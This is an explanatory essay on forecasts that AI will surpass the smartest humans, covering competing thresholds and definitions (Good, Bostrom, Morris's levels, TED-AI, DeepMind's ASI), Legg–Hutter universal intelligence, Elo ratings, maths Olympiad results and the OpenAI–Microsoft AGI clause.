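# Whether AI smarter than the smartest humans is near, and what that threshold means

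## The claim and the background needed to judge it

Mathematicians, philosophers and, more recently, the heads of technology companies have predicted that machines will one day outthink people. The latest predictions give dates, some as early as 2027. Forecasters often use nearly the same words for different events, so readers need to know which event a date refers to before they can use evidence about the pace of AI to judge it.

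Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and the AI company xAI, guessed in April 2024 that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year", meaning the end of 2025. *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* (Morris, 2024) reports a second guess from the same interview, that AI would be smarter than every human on earth within five years. The second guess adds to the first only if it means all humans combined, since an AI smarter than any one human is already smarter than each person individually. In another answer, quoted by BusinessLIVE (2024), Musk took "artificial general intelligence" to mean AI smarter than the smartest human, and thought it was probably a year or two away.

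In November 2026, AI podcast host Dwarkesh Patel made a forecast that sounds like Musk's with a later date. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030 and finds 2027 plausible.

The two forecasts describe very different machines. Suppose that human knowledge divides into a hundred fields, each scored from 0 to 100. The best chemist scores 100 in chemistry, perhaps 60 in the neighbouring sciences and almost nothing in Byzantine law, jazz harmony and most other fields, for an average of about 15. A machine that scores 50 in every field has a higher average than the chemist, and very likely than anyone else, because nobody has the time to become even middling at a hundred subjects. That machine has crossed the *any-individual threshold*, which means that its average is higher than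 every individual person's. But somebody is still better than it in each field, so it does not meet Patel's *best-in-every-field threshold* in any of them. Musk's five-year guess is closer to a third, *collective threshold*, at which AI outperforms large, well-organised groups of experts. A forecaster could consistently believe that AI has already passed the first threshold and will not reach the other two for decades.

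### Models, training and agents

An AI model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Today's leading models are neural networks, which are layers of simple units joined by connections that each have a numerical strength, or weight. Training sets these weights, so engineers do not write the model's rules by hand. The model produces an output, an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, and the cycle repeats an enormous number of times.

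The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, divides training into two main stages. In pre-training, a model processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model, in part through reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs to make them more likely. One kind of reinforcement learning relies on answers that a computer can check, as it often can in mathematics and programming. AI has advanced especially fast in those subjects, and much of the disagreement about when it will surpass the smartest humans is over whether this success will carry over to work where answers are harder to check.

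Training and running a model both take computing power, usually shortened to *compute*. "Reasoning" systems use extra compute when they run to write out intermediate steps before they answer, which lets them solve harder problems. The same model can therefore look mediocre with little compute and brilliant with a lot, which complicates any claim about how good it is.

A model on its own only produces outputs, so developers build it into a larger system to make a product. GPT-5, for example, was a model, while ChatGPT combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. An *agent* is a system that uses tools, such as a browser, a memory and a computer, to pursue a goal over many steps with little human help. A plain chatbot asked about a faulty program gives advice, while an agent opens the files, changes the code, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. Most skilled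 jobs consist of long chains of steps like these, so forecasts about replacing experts are mostly about agents.

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks used to score AI systems, such as a collection of graduate-level science questions. If human experts take the same test, their scores can be compared with those of AI systems, though the comparison is imperfect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which systems often do well on tests but worse in real work, sometimes because the test questions were already in the training data.

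*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, usually measured against the median person. *Superintelligence* is AI that exceeds people across virtually all cognitive tasks, though writers disagree about which people and by how much. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind paper (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), places AGI at roughly the median human and superintelligence above large groups of experts. It also says that a system only at expert level in every area would arguably count as a form of superintelligence. Musk uses "AGI" to mean AI smarter than the smartest human, which is a much higher threshold than the paper's.

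### What the strongest models can do

AI's rise in mathematics took about three years. Patel recalls that models in 2023 could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. In the autumn of 2026 an OpenAI model took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar reward. An Anthropic mathematician has since used an unreleased version of the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had defeated people for more than 150 years. According to Genewein and colleagues, AI has also moved a program of 500,000 lines from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and found and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system.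 But in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel argues that models still lack basic learning abilities, that this makes them less productive, and that it is naive to conclude that a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work.

Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI, and reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies hold models far more powerful than any they have released. Even those models do not yet far surpass human intellect in virtually every field. Mills doesn't quantify "far more powerful", so the claim is hard to use in a forecast, but it does mean that tests of public models understate what the most advanced models can do.

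### From Good's machine to the company forecasts

The argument behind most of today's forecasts dates from 1965, when the British mathematician Irving John Good published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, causing an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* credits the paper with the idea that later writers named the technological singularity.

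Good's definition is stricter than his argument requires. It describes a machine that beats everyone at every intellectual activity, but the intelligence explosion would start as soon as a machine was good enough at one of them, designing better machines. Many current forecasters first ask when AI will take over AI research, and then how long it would take from there to surpass humans in every other field.

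The philosopher Nick Bostrom took up Good's scenario in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about how such a machine might arise and whether people could control it. Within a decade, chief executives were using the term too. According to Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?*, Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested in 2024 that superintelligence could arrive "in a few thousand days". Two thousand days from 2024 would end in 2029 or 2030, and three thousand in 2032 or 2033. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has also predicted superintelligence in the coming years. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in a 2026 essay that AI might outperform humans in as little as a year or two, though Scienceline's *From AI to AGI* (2026) reports the claim as covering "a wide array of important tasks" rather than all tasks.

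Executives have an interest in making these predictions because the promise of such AI attracts investors, but they have also seen the unreleased models. Outsiders can't tell from either fact how far to trust the dates, so it helps to look at forecasters who explain their reasoning and give numerical estimates.

### How to read a forecast

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a group best known for its scenario *AI 2027*, published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which forecasts when two kinds of AI will arrive. A *superhuman AI researcher* (SAR) exists once a company would rather rely on automated AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. *Top-expert-dominating AI* (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Assuming "no substantial deliberate slowdown", all the forecasters think SAR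 will likely arrive in 2027. Their probabilities for TED-AI arriving before 2028 range from 35 to 65 percent.

Someone who gives TED-AI a 35 percent chance of arriving before 2028 thinks it probably won't arrive by then. Neither outcome would prove the forecast wrong, because a single outcome is little evidence of whether a probability was accurate. Judging a forecaster takes a long record, in which about 35 percent of the events given a 35 percent chance should have happened.

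The date in the headlines is usually a *median forecast*, the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of the group, gave SAR a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029, so his median was the end of 2028. Newspapers tend to turn this into "expects it in 2028", which leaves out the 50 percent chance he gave to SAR arriving in 2029 or later, or possibly never.

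A late median can also leave a lot of probability on early dates. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median of 2040 for full automation, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, asked both a narrower question: how likely is an intelligence explosion to produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029? Kokotajlo put the chance above 50 percent and Erdil at around 20 percent, and they agreed that this was not a huge difference. A 20 percent chance of something so drastic within about two years calls for much the same preparations as a 50 percent chance.

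A range can show either disagreement between forecasters or one forecaster's own doubt. The 35 to 65 percent range for TED-AI shows how far colleagues disagree. Because they share much of their evidence and modelling, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be. If a single forecaster gives an 80 percent interval from 2027 to 2045, that normally leaves a 10 percent chance that the event comes earlier and a 10 percent chance that it comes later or not at all. A group could agree on that interval and still have very little idea of the date.

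The forecast assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown," so it applies only if companies and governments do not hold AI back on purpose. To get an unconditional forecast, a reader also has to guess how likely a slowdown is and how much it would change the odds. As an illustration, if the chance of TED-AI by some date is 50 percent without a slowdown and 10 percent with one, and a slowdown has a 30 percent chance of happening, the overall chance is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 38 percent. A slowdown is a real possibility. Mills reports that some insiders at the two companies want training of new models to stop, that OpenAI has adopted safety rules that could slow its releases, and that Anthropic says it may slow down or hold back. Slower releases would not by themselves delay the threshold, since a company can cross it with a model it never sells. If companies do slow down, a missed date will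 not show that the forecaster was mistaken, because the forecast's condition was not met.

The greatest source of confusion is which event is being predicted. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at one in three if development doesn't slow down. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) describes this superintelligence as powerful enough to overthrow the government, which is a test of power as much as of intellect. According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), a "timeline" may run to the first system with some particular ability, the first effects in the physical world, the moment when humans drop out of AI research, or the point after which human decisions no longer matter. These events could happen years apart. Mowshowitz puts the chance of SAR in 2027 at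 somewhat under 50 percent.

One can also accept the early date for one field and reject it for the rest. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert fully agrees with colleagues in industry that within a few years models will be superhuman at the engineering behind large AI systems. But Lambert (2026) argues in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* that better engineering will make experiments easier to run without making the models dramatically different in kind.

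## What "smarter than any human" can mean

A forecaster who says that AI will be "smarter than any human" by 2028 has not specified which humans and tasks the comparison covers, how large and reliable the AI's lead must be, or how much time, equipment and money each side may use. Two forecasters can therefore agree about everything the AI will be able to do but disagree about whether it will be smarter than any human.

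### The four choices

The humans in the comparison might be average adults, the best living specialists or a whole research institute. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) compares AI only with adults who already have the relevant skill, so a system that writes English essays is compared with people who are literate and fluent in English. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. These groups can set very different thresholds, since beating 99 percent of the general public on a physics test is far easier than beating 99 percent of physicists.

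Both percentiles are far below the level of the best person alive. If a million people have a skill, 10,000 are in the top 1 percent. Random samples almost never include the very best people. In a country of 300 million, a sample of 1,000 people has about a one in 3,000 chance of including any of the 100 best at something. Burnell and colleagues consider requiring an AI to match the top scorer in their sample, but point out that it is hard to put error bars on a maximum.

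The threshold depends on the choice of tasks as much as the choice of people. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by "economically valuable work", and Morris and colleagues object that artistic creativity and emotional intelligence may have no clear price. The AI researcher Gary Marcus once proposed five tests that included cooking in an arbitrary kitchen, which a system without a robot body can't attempt. Morris and colleagues leave out physical work but include what they call metacognitive tasks, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. They don't specify which tasks a system must pass, or how many, though they expect the share to be very high but probably below 100 percent. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticize this scheme for having only "narrow" and "general" systems, with nothing in between. They prefer five levels of generality, based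 on the breadth of tasks an agent has mastered.

A system's average lead over humans doesn't show how consistent that lead is across tasks. A system that scores 90 on every task has the same average as one that scores 100 on nine tasks out of ten and zero on the tenth. The erratic system might make a better research assistant, but it would be too unreliable to fly a plane. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) defines a stricter score, the highest level that a system reaches on at least a chosen share of its tasks. If that share is 95 percent, the steady system scores 90 and the erratic one scores zero.

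Repeated attempts complicate this further, because AI systems can give very different answers to the same question. A model that solves a problem 20 percent of the time has an 89 percent chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts. That counts as solving the problem only if someone can pick out the right answer, which is much easier in mathematics than in history or business strategy.

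Finally, comparing AI with people requires rules about resources. Burnell and colleagues would give both the same instructions and the same access to outside tools, but would test an AI together with any tools built into it. They admit that this is a little like concluding that people become more intelligent when someone hands them a calculator. The rules should also cover cost. An AI that matched the best tax lawyer for a billion dollars a case would be a major scientific achievement, but it would be too expensive to compete with tax lawyers. That might change fairly soon. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of running a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold each year, which would bring a billion dollars down to about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. On that trend, AI could reach a threshold that ignores cost most of a decade before it reaches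 one that requires it to be affordable.

### Where the main definitions stand

Good's 1965 definition requires a machine to surpass every person at every intellectual activity, but doesn't specify by how much or with what resources. Taken literally, it is almost impossible to satisfy, because a machine that surpassed everyone at everything else would still fail if one poet wrote better sonnets.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* defines the term as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in "virtually all" domains of interest. The definition is vague about which humans the intellect must exceed. Bostrom also counts speed as a form of superintelligence, so a mind that could do only what people do, but far faster, would qualify.

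Morris and colleagues replace the single threshold with five levels. Level 1, "Emerging", is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. Level 2, "Competent", is at least as good as the median skilled adult. Level 3, "Expert", reaches the 90th percentile of skilled adults, and Level 4, "Exceptional", reaches the 99th. Level 5, "Superhuman", outperforms 100 percent of humans. They also rate narrow systems, and put AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, at Level 5 for that one task. A general system's level is the minimum it achieves on most tasks, so a general Level 5 system, which they call artificial superintelligence, could still do worse than people at a few things. Although only one percentage point separates Level 4 from Level 5, that gap covers the whole range from a very good professional to the best in the world.

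The AI Futures Project's TED-AI is close to Level 5, and any margin over the top experts is enough.

Genewein and colleagues set a much higher threshold. Their artificial superintelligence (ASI) must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, using the technology and learning available in 2010, and it must do so in about a tenth of the time or less. The experts' combined labour amounts to hundreds of thousands of years, roughly the output of an entire research field or a large corporation over a decade. The experts are limited to what was available in 2010 because they could otherwise build a superintelligence and hand the problem to it, and then no AI would ever outperform them.

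Genewein and colleagues also consider a "human obsolescence" definition, under which an AI is superintelligent once it performs virtually as well alone as with a large group of people. In chess, the test would be whether a team of grandmasters could still improve on the best engine's moves. This bar is probably higher than the one about 2010 experts, perhaps by a lot, because people might still add something useful long after AI had overtaken them. Genewein and colleagues set the definition aside because its name could wrongly suggest that people would no longer be needed. Even if people could add nothing to an AI's thinking, they would still have to direct it towards things that people find worthwhile.

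| Definition | Which humans | Which tasks | Size of lead | Time, tools and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good's ultraintelligent machine | Every individual | All intellectual activities | Far ahead | Open |
| Bostrom's superintelligence | Humans in general | Virtually all domains of interest | Great | Open |
| OpenAI's charter (AGI) | Humans in general | Most economically valuable work | Any | Open |
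| Morris and colleagues, Level 2 | Median skilled adult | Most non-physical tasks | None needed | Open |
| Morris and colleagues, Level 5 | Every individual | Most non-physical tasks | Any | Open |
| TED-AI | Top experts | Virtually all cognitive tasks | Any | Open |
| Genewein and colleagues, ASI | Tens of thousands of experts together | Virtually all tasks | Reliable | Ten years against one; 2010 technology; cost open |
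| Human obsolescence | A large group using the AI | Intelligence in general | People add virtually nothing | People have the AI itself |

The last column is mostly empty, so a company could meet most of these thresholds with a system that takes a month and a huge amount of money to answer each question.

Musk is not the only one to use "AGI" for AI that surpasses the smartest humans. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists several definitions, including one under which AGI arrives only when AI performs all human cognitive skills "better than the smartest humans".

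### A measure without people in it

All these definitions compare machines with people. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) tried to define intelligence without mentioning people, as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

In their setup, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number, and the agent replies with an action. Almost any game, puzzle or job fits this pattern with a little imagination. The agent's aim is to collect as much reward as it can, and the total reward available in any environment is at most 1. The agent's universal intelligence is then

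$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi .$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, $\mu$ is an environment and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward stays within the limit. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so an environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description about one in a million.

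Infinitely many environments can't all count equally, so they have to be weighted. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence is the best. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which Morris and colleagues rate at Level 4 for its one task, therefore has very low universal intelligence. It collects a lot of reward in chess, but chess is a fairly complex environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue is useless everywhere else. A crude program that keeps a table of its past actions and usually repeats whichever brought the most reward would score higher, because it would collect some reward in almost every environment.

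Nobody can calculate the score exactly, for a machine or a person, because it depends on $K$, the length of the shortest program that describes an environment. Finding a short program gives an upper limit on $K$, but proving that it is the shortest means ruling out every shorter one. Running them all does not help, because some will still be running years later, and no general method can determine which of those will eventually stop. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes the measure as only "asymptotically computable", meaning that a computer can get closer and closer to the true value without ever reaching it, and proposes an approximation that could serve as a practical test.

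The choice of weights is also disputed. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights. Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, accept that an average over all computable worlds may not be the right guide to what AI can do in ours, and suggest that the average could cover only tasks of current and future human interest. They use the measure mainly to argue that intelligence lies on a continuum, with no natural line where AGI or superintelligence begins.

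The formula adds up performance over all environments, so even an exact score could show only whether an AI had crossed the any-individual threshold.

### Three specialists and one machine

To see how the three thresholds differ, suppose there are three fields, each with one specialist who scores 95 out of 100 in their own field and 60 in each of the other two. An AI scores 80 in all three.

| | Field A | Field B | Field C | Total |
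|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist A | 95 | 60 | 60 | 215 |
| Specialist B | 60 | 95 | 60 | 215 |
| Specialist C | 60 | 60 | 95 | 215 |
| The three as a team | 95 | 95 | 95 | 285 |
| AI | 80 | 80 | 80 | 240 |

Suppose an AI and three people are tested in three fields. The AI scores 80 in each field, and its total of 240 beats every individual's total of 215. But it loses in every field to the best person in that field, who scores 95. It also loses to the three people working as a team, who total 285 by giving each question to whoever knows the most about it.

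To state the three thresholds exactly, let $a$ be the AI, and let $s(x,f)$ be the score of $x$ in field $f$, where $x$ can be a person, a group or an AI. Each field has a weight $w_f$, and the weights add up to 1. The overall score is $S(x) = \sum_f w_f\, s(x,f)$.

- The AI crosses the *any-individual threshold* when $S(a) > S(h)$ for every person $h$.
- It crosses the *best-in-every-field threshold* when $s(a,f) \ge s(h,f)$ for every person $h$ and every field $f$.
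- It crosses the *collective threshold* when $s(a,f) > s(G,f)$ for every field $f$ and every large, well-organised group of experts $G$.

In practice, forecasters usually say "virtually every field", so that one stubborn exception doesn't hold everything up.

If everyone gets the same time and tools, the thresholds come in order of difficulty. Genewein and colleagues credit a group with the best result it could achieve, even if that means letting its strongest member work alone. A group therefore never scores below its best member, so an AI that outperforms every group also outperforms every individual in every field. An AI that is at least as good as the best person in every field will have a higher overall score than anyone, unless a single person is the world's best at everything. Passing an easier threshold doesn't imply passing a harder one. The AI in the example has crossed the any-individual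 threshold but is far from the other two.

The any-individual threshold is also the easiest to manipulate, because it depends on how the fields are weighted. If field A has more than four-sevenths of the total weight, specialist A overtakes the AI. The best-in-every-field threshold doesn't use weights, so it can't be manipulated this way.

The result also depends on how the scores are combined. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) rates AI systems on ten abilities and combines the ratings with a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes a root, so one very low score drags down the whole. An AI that scores 100, 100 and 20 in the three fields has a higher total than each specialist, 220 against 215, but a lower geometric mean, about 58 against about 70. Today's AI systems are uneven in much this way, so a forecaster who adds scores and one who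 multiplies them could put the any-individual threshold years apart.

TED-AI and Good's machine both fall under the best-in-every-field threshold, though Good's machine must exceed it by a wide margin. Genewein and colleagues define ASI using a version of the collective threshold in which the experts' technology is fixed at its 2010 level.

### Does the comparison make sense?

Some critics think "human level" is too vague to be a target. Majumdar argues that "human" is not a well-defined point of comparison, because people differ in upbringing, education and tools, and nobody has agreed on a list of tasks or a limit on resources. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* adds that intelligence has many dimensions, so AI would surely be far above people in some while still well below them in others.

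Both objections are right about "human level", which would require one number to stand for eight billion people. They are weaker against the three thresholds, because in any field with an agreed test, somebody has the highest score, however much people vary. That person may be hard to find, but the threshold is still defined. Majumdar concludes that claims about AGI are undefined, rather than false, until someone specifies the tasks, how often each one comes up, how to score them and what resources the system may use, which forecasters can do but most don't.

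Majumdar also proves that a system can lose its AGI status after an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks. How worrying this is depends on the kind of change. If examiners replace 2 percent of the tasks with new ones, an average score out of 100 can fall by at most 2 points, so a system with a large lead keeps it. If they slightly reword every task, the drop has no such limit, and the score of a system that relied on familiar phrasing could collapse. A careful test of any threshold would therefore include reworded tasks.

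Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* cites a related complaint from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who has argued that people redefine "real intelligence" whenever a machine meets the existing definition. Chess seemed to be a test of thinking until Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test in 2025 by convincing judges in conversation that it was human, but this received little news coverage.

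Moving the goalposts is sometimes the right response, though. People once thought that playing chess well required broad intelligence, and Deep Blue showed that it didn't, so chess was the wrong test. Changing the test would be harder to justify if someone listed tasks covering everything they meant by intelligence, watched an AI do them all, and then asked for more.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models under human direction, finds that differing definitions explain some of the disagreement among forecasters. But people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions even when they use the same definition, so clear definitions will not end the argument about dates.

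#### Humans are not general either

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, question the human side of the comparison. They argue that people are specialists who evolved to survive in the physical world and can't perceive their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen may be the greatest chess player in history, but he plays badly compared with a modern computer, and people admire him because other people play even worse.

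Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, a brain is general in the same way as a computer, because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that within their actual limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

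Goldfeder and colleagues have the stronger argument, but none of the three thresholds depends on whether human intelligence is general. Each requires only a list of tasks and the best human performance on each task. If people are good at only a tiny fraction of all possible problems, AI can still surpass the smartest humans by being better at those problems.

The argument does matter when choosing the list. Suppose the three-field example gains a fourth field, mental arithmetic with 20-digit numbers, in which the AI scores 100 and each specialist scores 5. The AI's total rises to 340 and the team's to 290. The AI now beats the team on the total without improving at anything, although it still loses by 15 points in each of the original fields. Anyone who relies on an overall score can make the date earlier by adding tasks that people are bad at, or later by leaving them out.

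Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI as a goal with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can learn to exceed people at anything important they do and can also do tasks that people can't. They would measure it by how quickly a system adapts to new tasks. They expect specialised systems to outperform general ones, partly because of the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no single learning method is best for every possible problem. But the theorem covers all possible problems, including endless ones that have no pattern and that nobody will ever want to solve, so it doesn't rule out one method that is excellent at everything people do. Even if specialised systems are better, a company could put a thousand of them behind a single chat window, and the combined system could still cross the best-in-every-field threshold.

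#### People with AI are a moving target

People get more capable as their tools improve, and AI is now one of their tools. Suppose a specialist scores 95 alone, an AI scores 97 alone, and the specialist scores 99 with the AI's help. The AI has overtaken the specialist if the comparison is with unaided people, but not under the human obsolescence definition, because the specialist still adds two points to the AI's score.

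Forecasters can keep the threshold from moving by fixing in advance which tools the humans may use. Genewein and colleagues limit them to 2010 technology. The AI Futures Project similarly compares its superhuman AI researcher (SAR) with the best human researchers working without AI. But these comparisons become less realistic every year, since no company in 2030 will be choosing between an AI and a chemist who has only the tools of 2010. Morris and colleagues suggest that the choice of tools may depend on the task. To judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough, they would compare it with a driver who has modern safety aids, because that is the driver it would replace.

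To determine when AI becomes smarter than any human, it is better to compare it with people working without AI. People who use AI improve with each new model, so AI alone might never surpass them, even if it did nearly all the work. An employer deciding whether to keep a specialist should compare AI working alone with the specialist using AI.

### Who could declare the threshold met

In 2024 Altman said that AGI no longer seemed like a single moment and that people would probably not agree on the month or even the year it arrived, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* This was awkward for OpenAI because it had a contract that depended on the date.

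*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows OpenAI's contract with Microsoft through its revisions. For years, Microsoft stood to lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. The charter's phrase "most economically valuable work" was much too vague to settle a dispute over those rights. In December 2024, The Information reported that the two companies had agreed on a more concrete definition, under which OpenAI would achieve AGI when its systems could generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. Accountants could check whether this definition had been met, but it measures commercial success, so an unremarkable product with enough captive customers could meet it.

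Microsoft (2025) announced in October that an independent expert panel would now verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or through 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one, which is a good reason to leave the verdict to outsiders. The announcement did not name the panel's members or describe the test they would use.

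The panel appears to have lost its purpose within six months. In February 2026 the companies said that the contract's definition of AGI and the process for confirming it had not changed. On April 27, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement under which it will keep paying Microsoft through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud provider. Willison concludes that the AGI clause no longer applies. This is an inference, since the announcement mentions neither AGI nor the panel. But the payments and the exclusive rights no longer depend on a declaration of AGI, so the panel has little left to decide, if it still exists.

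Majumdar argues that no computable procedure can certify AGI without error, drawing on a classic result that no program can correctly decide, for every other program, whether it has a given interesting behaviour. A panel could still judge a single system with a known margin of error, as regulators do with medicines. If an AI succeeds on 950 out of 1,000 randomly chosen tasks, its true success rate on tasks of that kind is probably within about 1.4 percentage points of 95 percent.

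A panel could judge the any-individual and best-in-every-field thresholds in this way if it settled the four choices beforehand and persuaded enough of the world's best people to sit the tests. The collective threshold is much harder to judge, because a direct test would require assembling tens of thousands of experts, taking away every technology invented since 2010 and waiting ten years to see how they do. Nobody is going to do that, so a panel would have to rely on indirect evidence, such as whether the AI could quickly solve problems that whole research fields had worked on for decades without success.

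The question of who decides may soon come up again. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and his OpenAI colleague Greg Brockman want AI companies to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets, with safeguards in place before each step up. Somebody would have to decide when a system had reached the next step. Every company would have a reason to declare each step late, whereas the old contract gave OpenAI a financial reason to declare AGI early.

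## How AI is measured against the best humans

A panel ruling on any of these thresholds would need test results. Many exist, but most of the tests were designed when people wondered whether AI could match a good student or a competent programmer, and they work well up to about that level. Near the top of the human range, each test fails in a different way.

### Head-to-head ratings

The obvious way to find out which of two chess players is stronger is to have them play each other. Around 1960 the physicist Arpad Elo worked out how to turn a long list of such results into a rating for every player. If player A has rating $R_A$ and player B has rating $R_B$, A's expected score in a game is

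$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}},$$

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Equal ratings give 0.5, and a 400-point lead gives 10/11, or about 0.91. After the game, A's rating changes by $K(S_A - E_A)$, where $S_A$ is the actual score and $K$ is a constant, often 20. A favourite with a 400-point lead therefore gains less than 2 points by winning and drops 18 by losing. Over many games the ratings settle where the predictions match the results.

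Magnus Carlsen's rating peaked at 2,882, the highest any person has reached, while computer-chess lists rate the best engines at around 3,600. The Elo formula gives the engine an expected score of 0.984 per game, so Carlsen would score fewer than two points in a hundred games on average. That estimate is uncertain because engine ratings come from games against other engines. Top players stopped playing engines on even terms in the 2000s, so nobody knows how closely the two rating scales match.

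Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, applies the same idea to office work. It gives two models the same request for a document or spreadsheet, and a Google model picks the better result. In one round GPT-5.2 scored 1,428 points and the Chinese model GLM-4.7 scored 1,185, a gap that implies GPT-5.2 would win about 80 percent of the time.

Elo ratings have no maximum, which is an advantage for measuring ability beyond human level. But they can only measure the gap between two players if the weaker one sometimes wins or draws. If an AI beats the best person in all of a hundred games, the best-fitting gap is infinite, and the results can't distinguish a large lead from an enormous one. In most work, unlike chess, someone also has to judge which answer is better. When both answers are beyond what the judge could write or check, the judge is probably choosing on style.

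### Exams with human scores

An exam is easier to interpret because everyone answers the same questions and the best human score is on record. But it has a maximum score, so it can't measure ability beyond that point.

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six problems worth seven points each. Contestants must write full proofs, so a lucky answer earns little. In 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that dots-note-3.0, a model from the Chinese company RedNote (also called Xiaohongshu), scored the full 42 in July 2026. Huawei announced a perfect score the same week. InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the results, reports that the companies received the problems only after the human contestants had finished, and had to submit by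 a deadline. RedNote said that the rules banned human help and that its solutions went to the organisers for grading.

Seven of the 666 human contestants also had perfect scores, so the exam can't rank either AI above them, however good the AI is. A system that solved every problem easily and one that barely solved the sixth would both get 42. RedNote's dots-note-3.0, for example, is the lightest of three related models, and the two larger ones could not score higher. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the same problems to four more models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot, and reported 42 for each. Contestants must also be under 20, so the world's best mathematicians don't take part. The Standard's title *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* is about as strong a claim as the result can support, if "humans" means the best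 school students.

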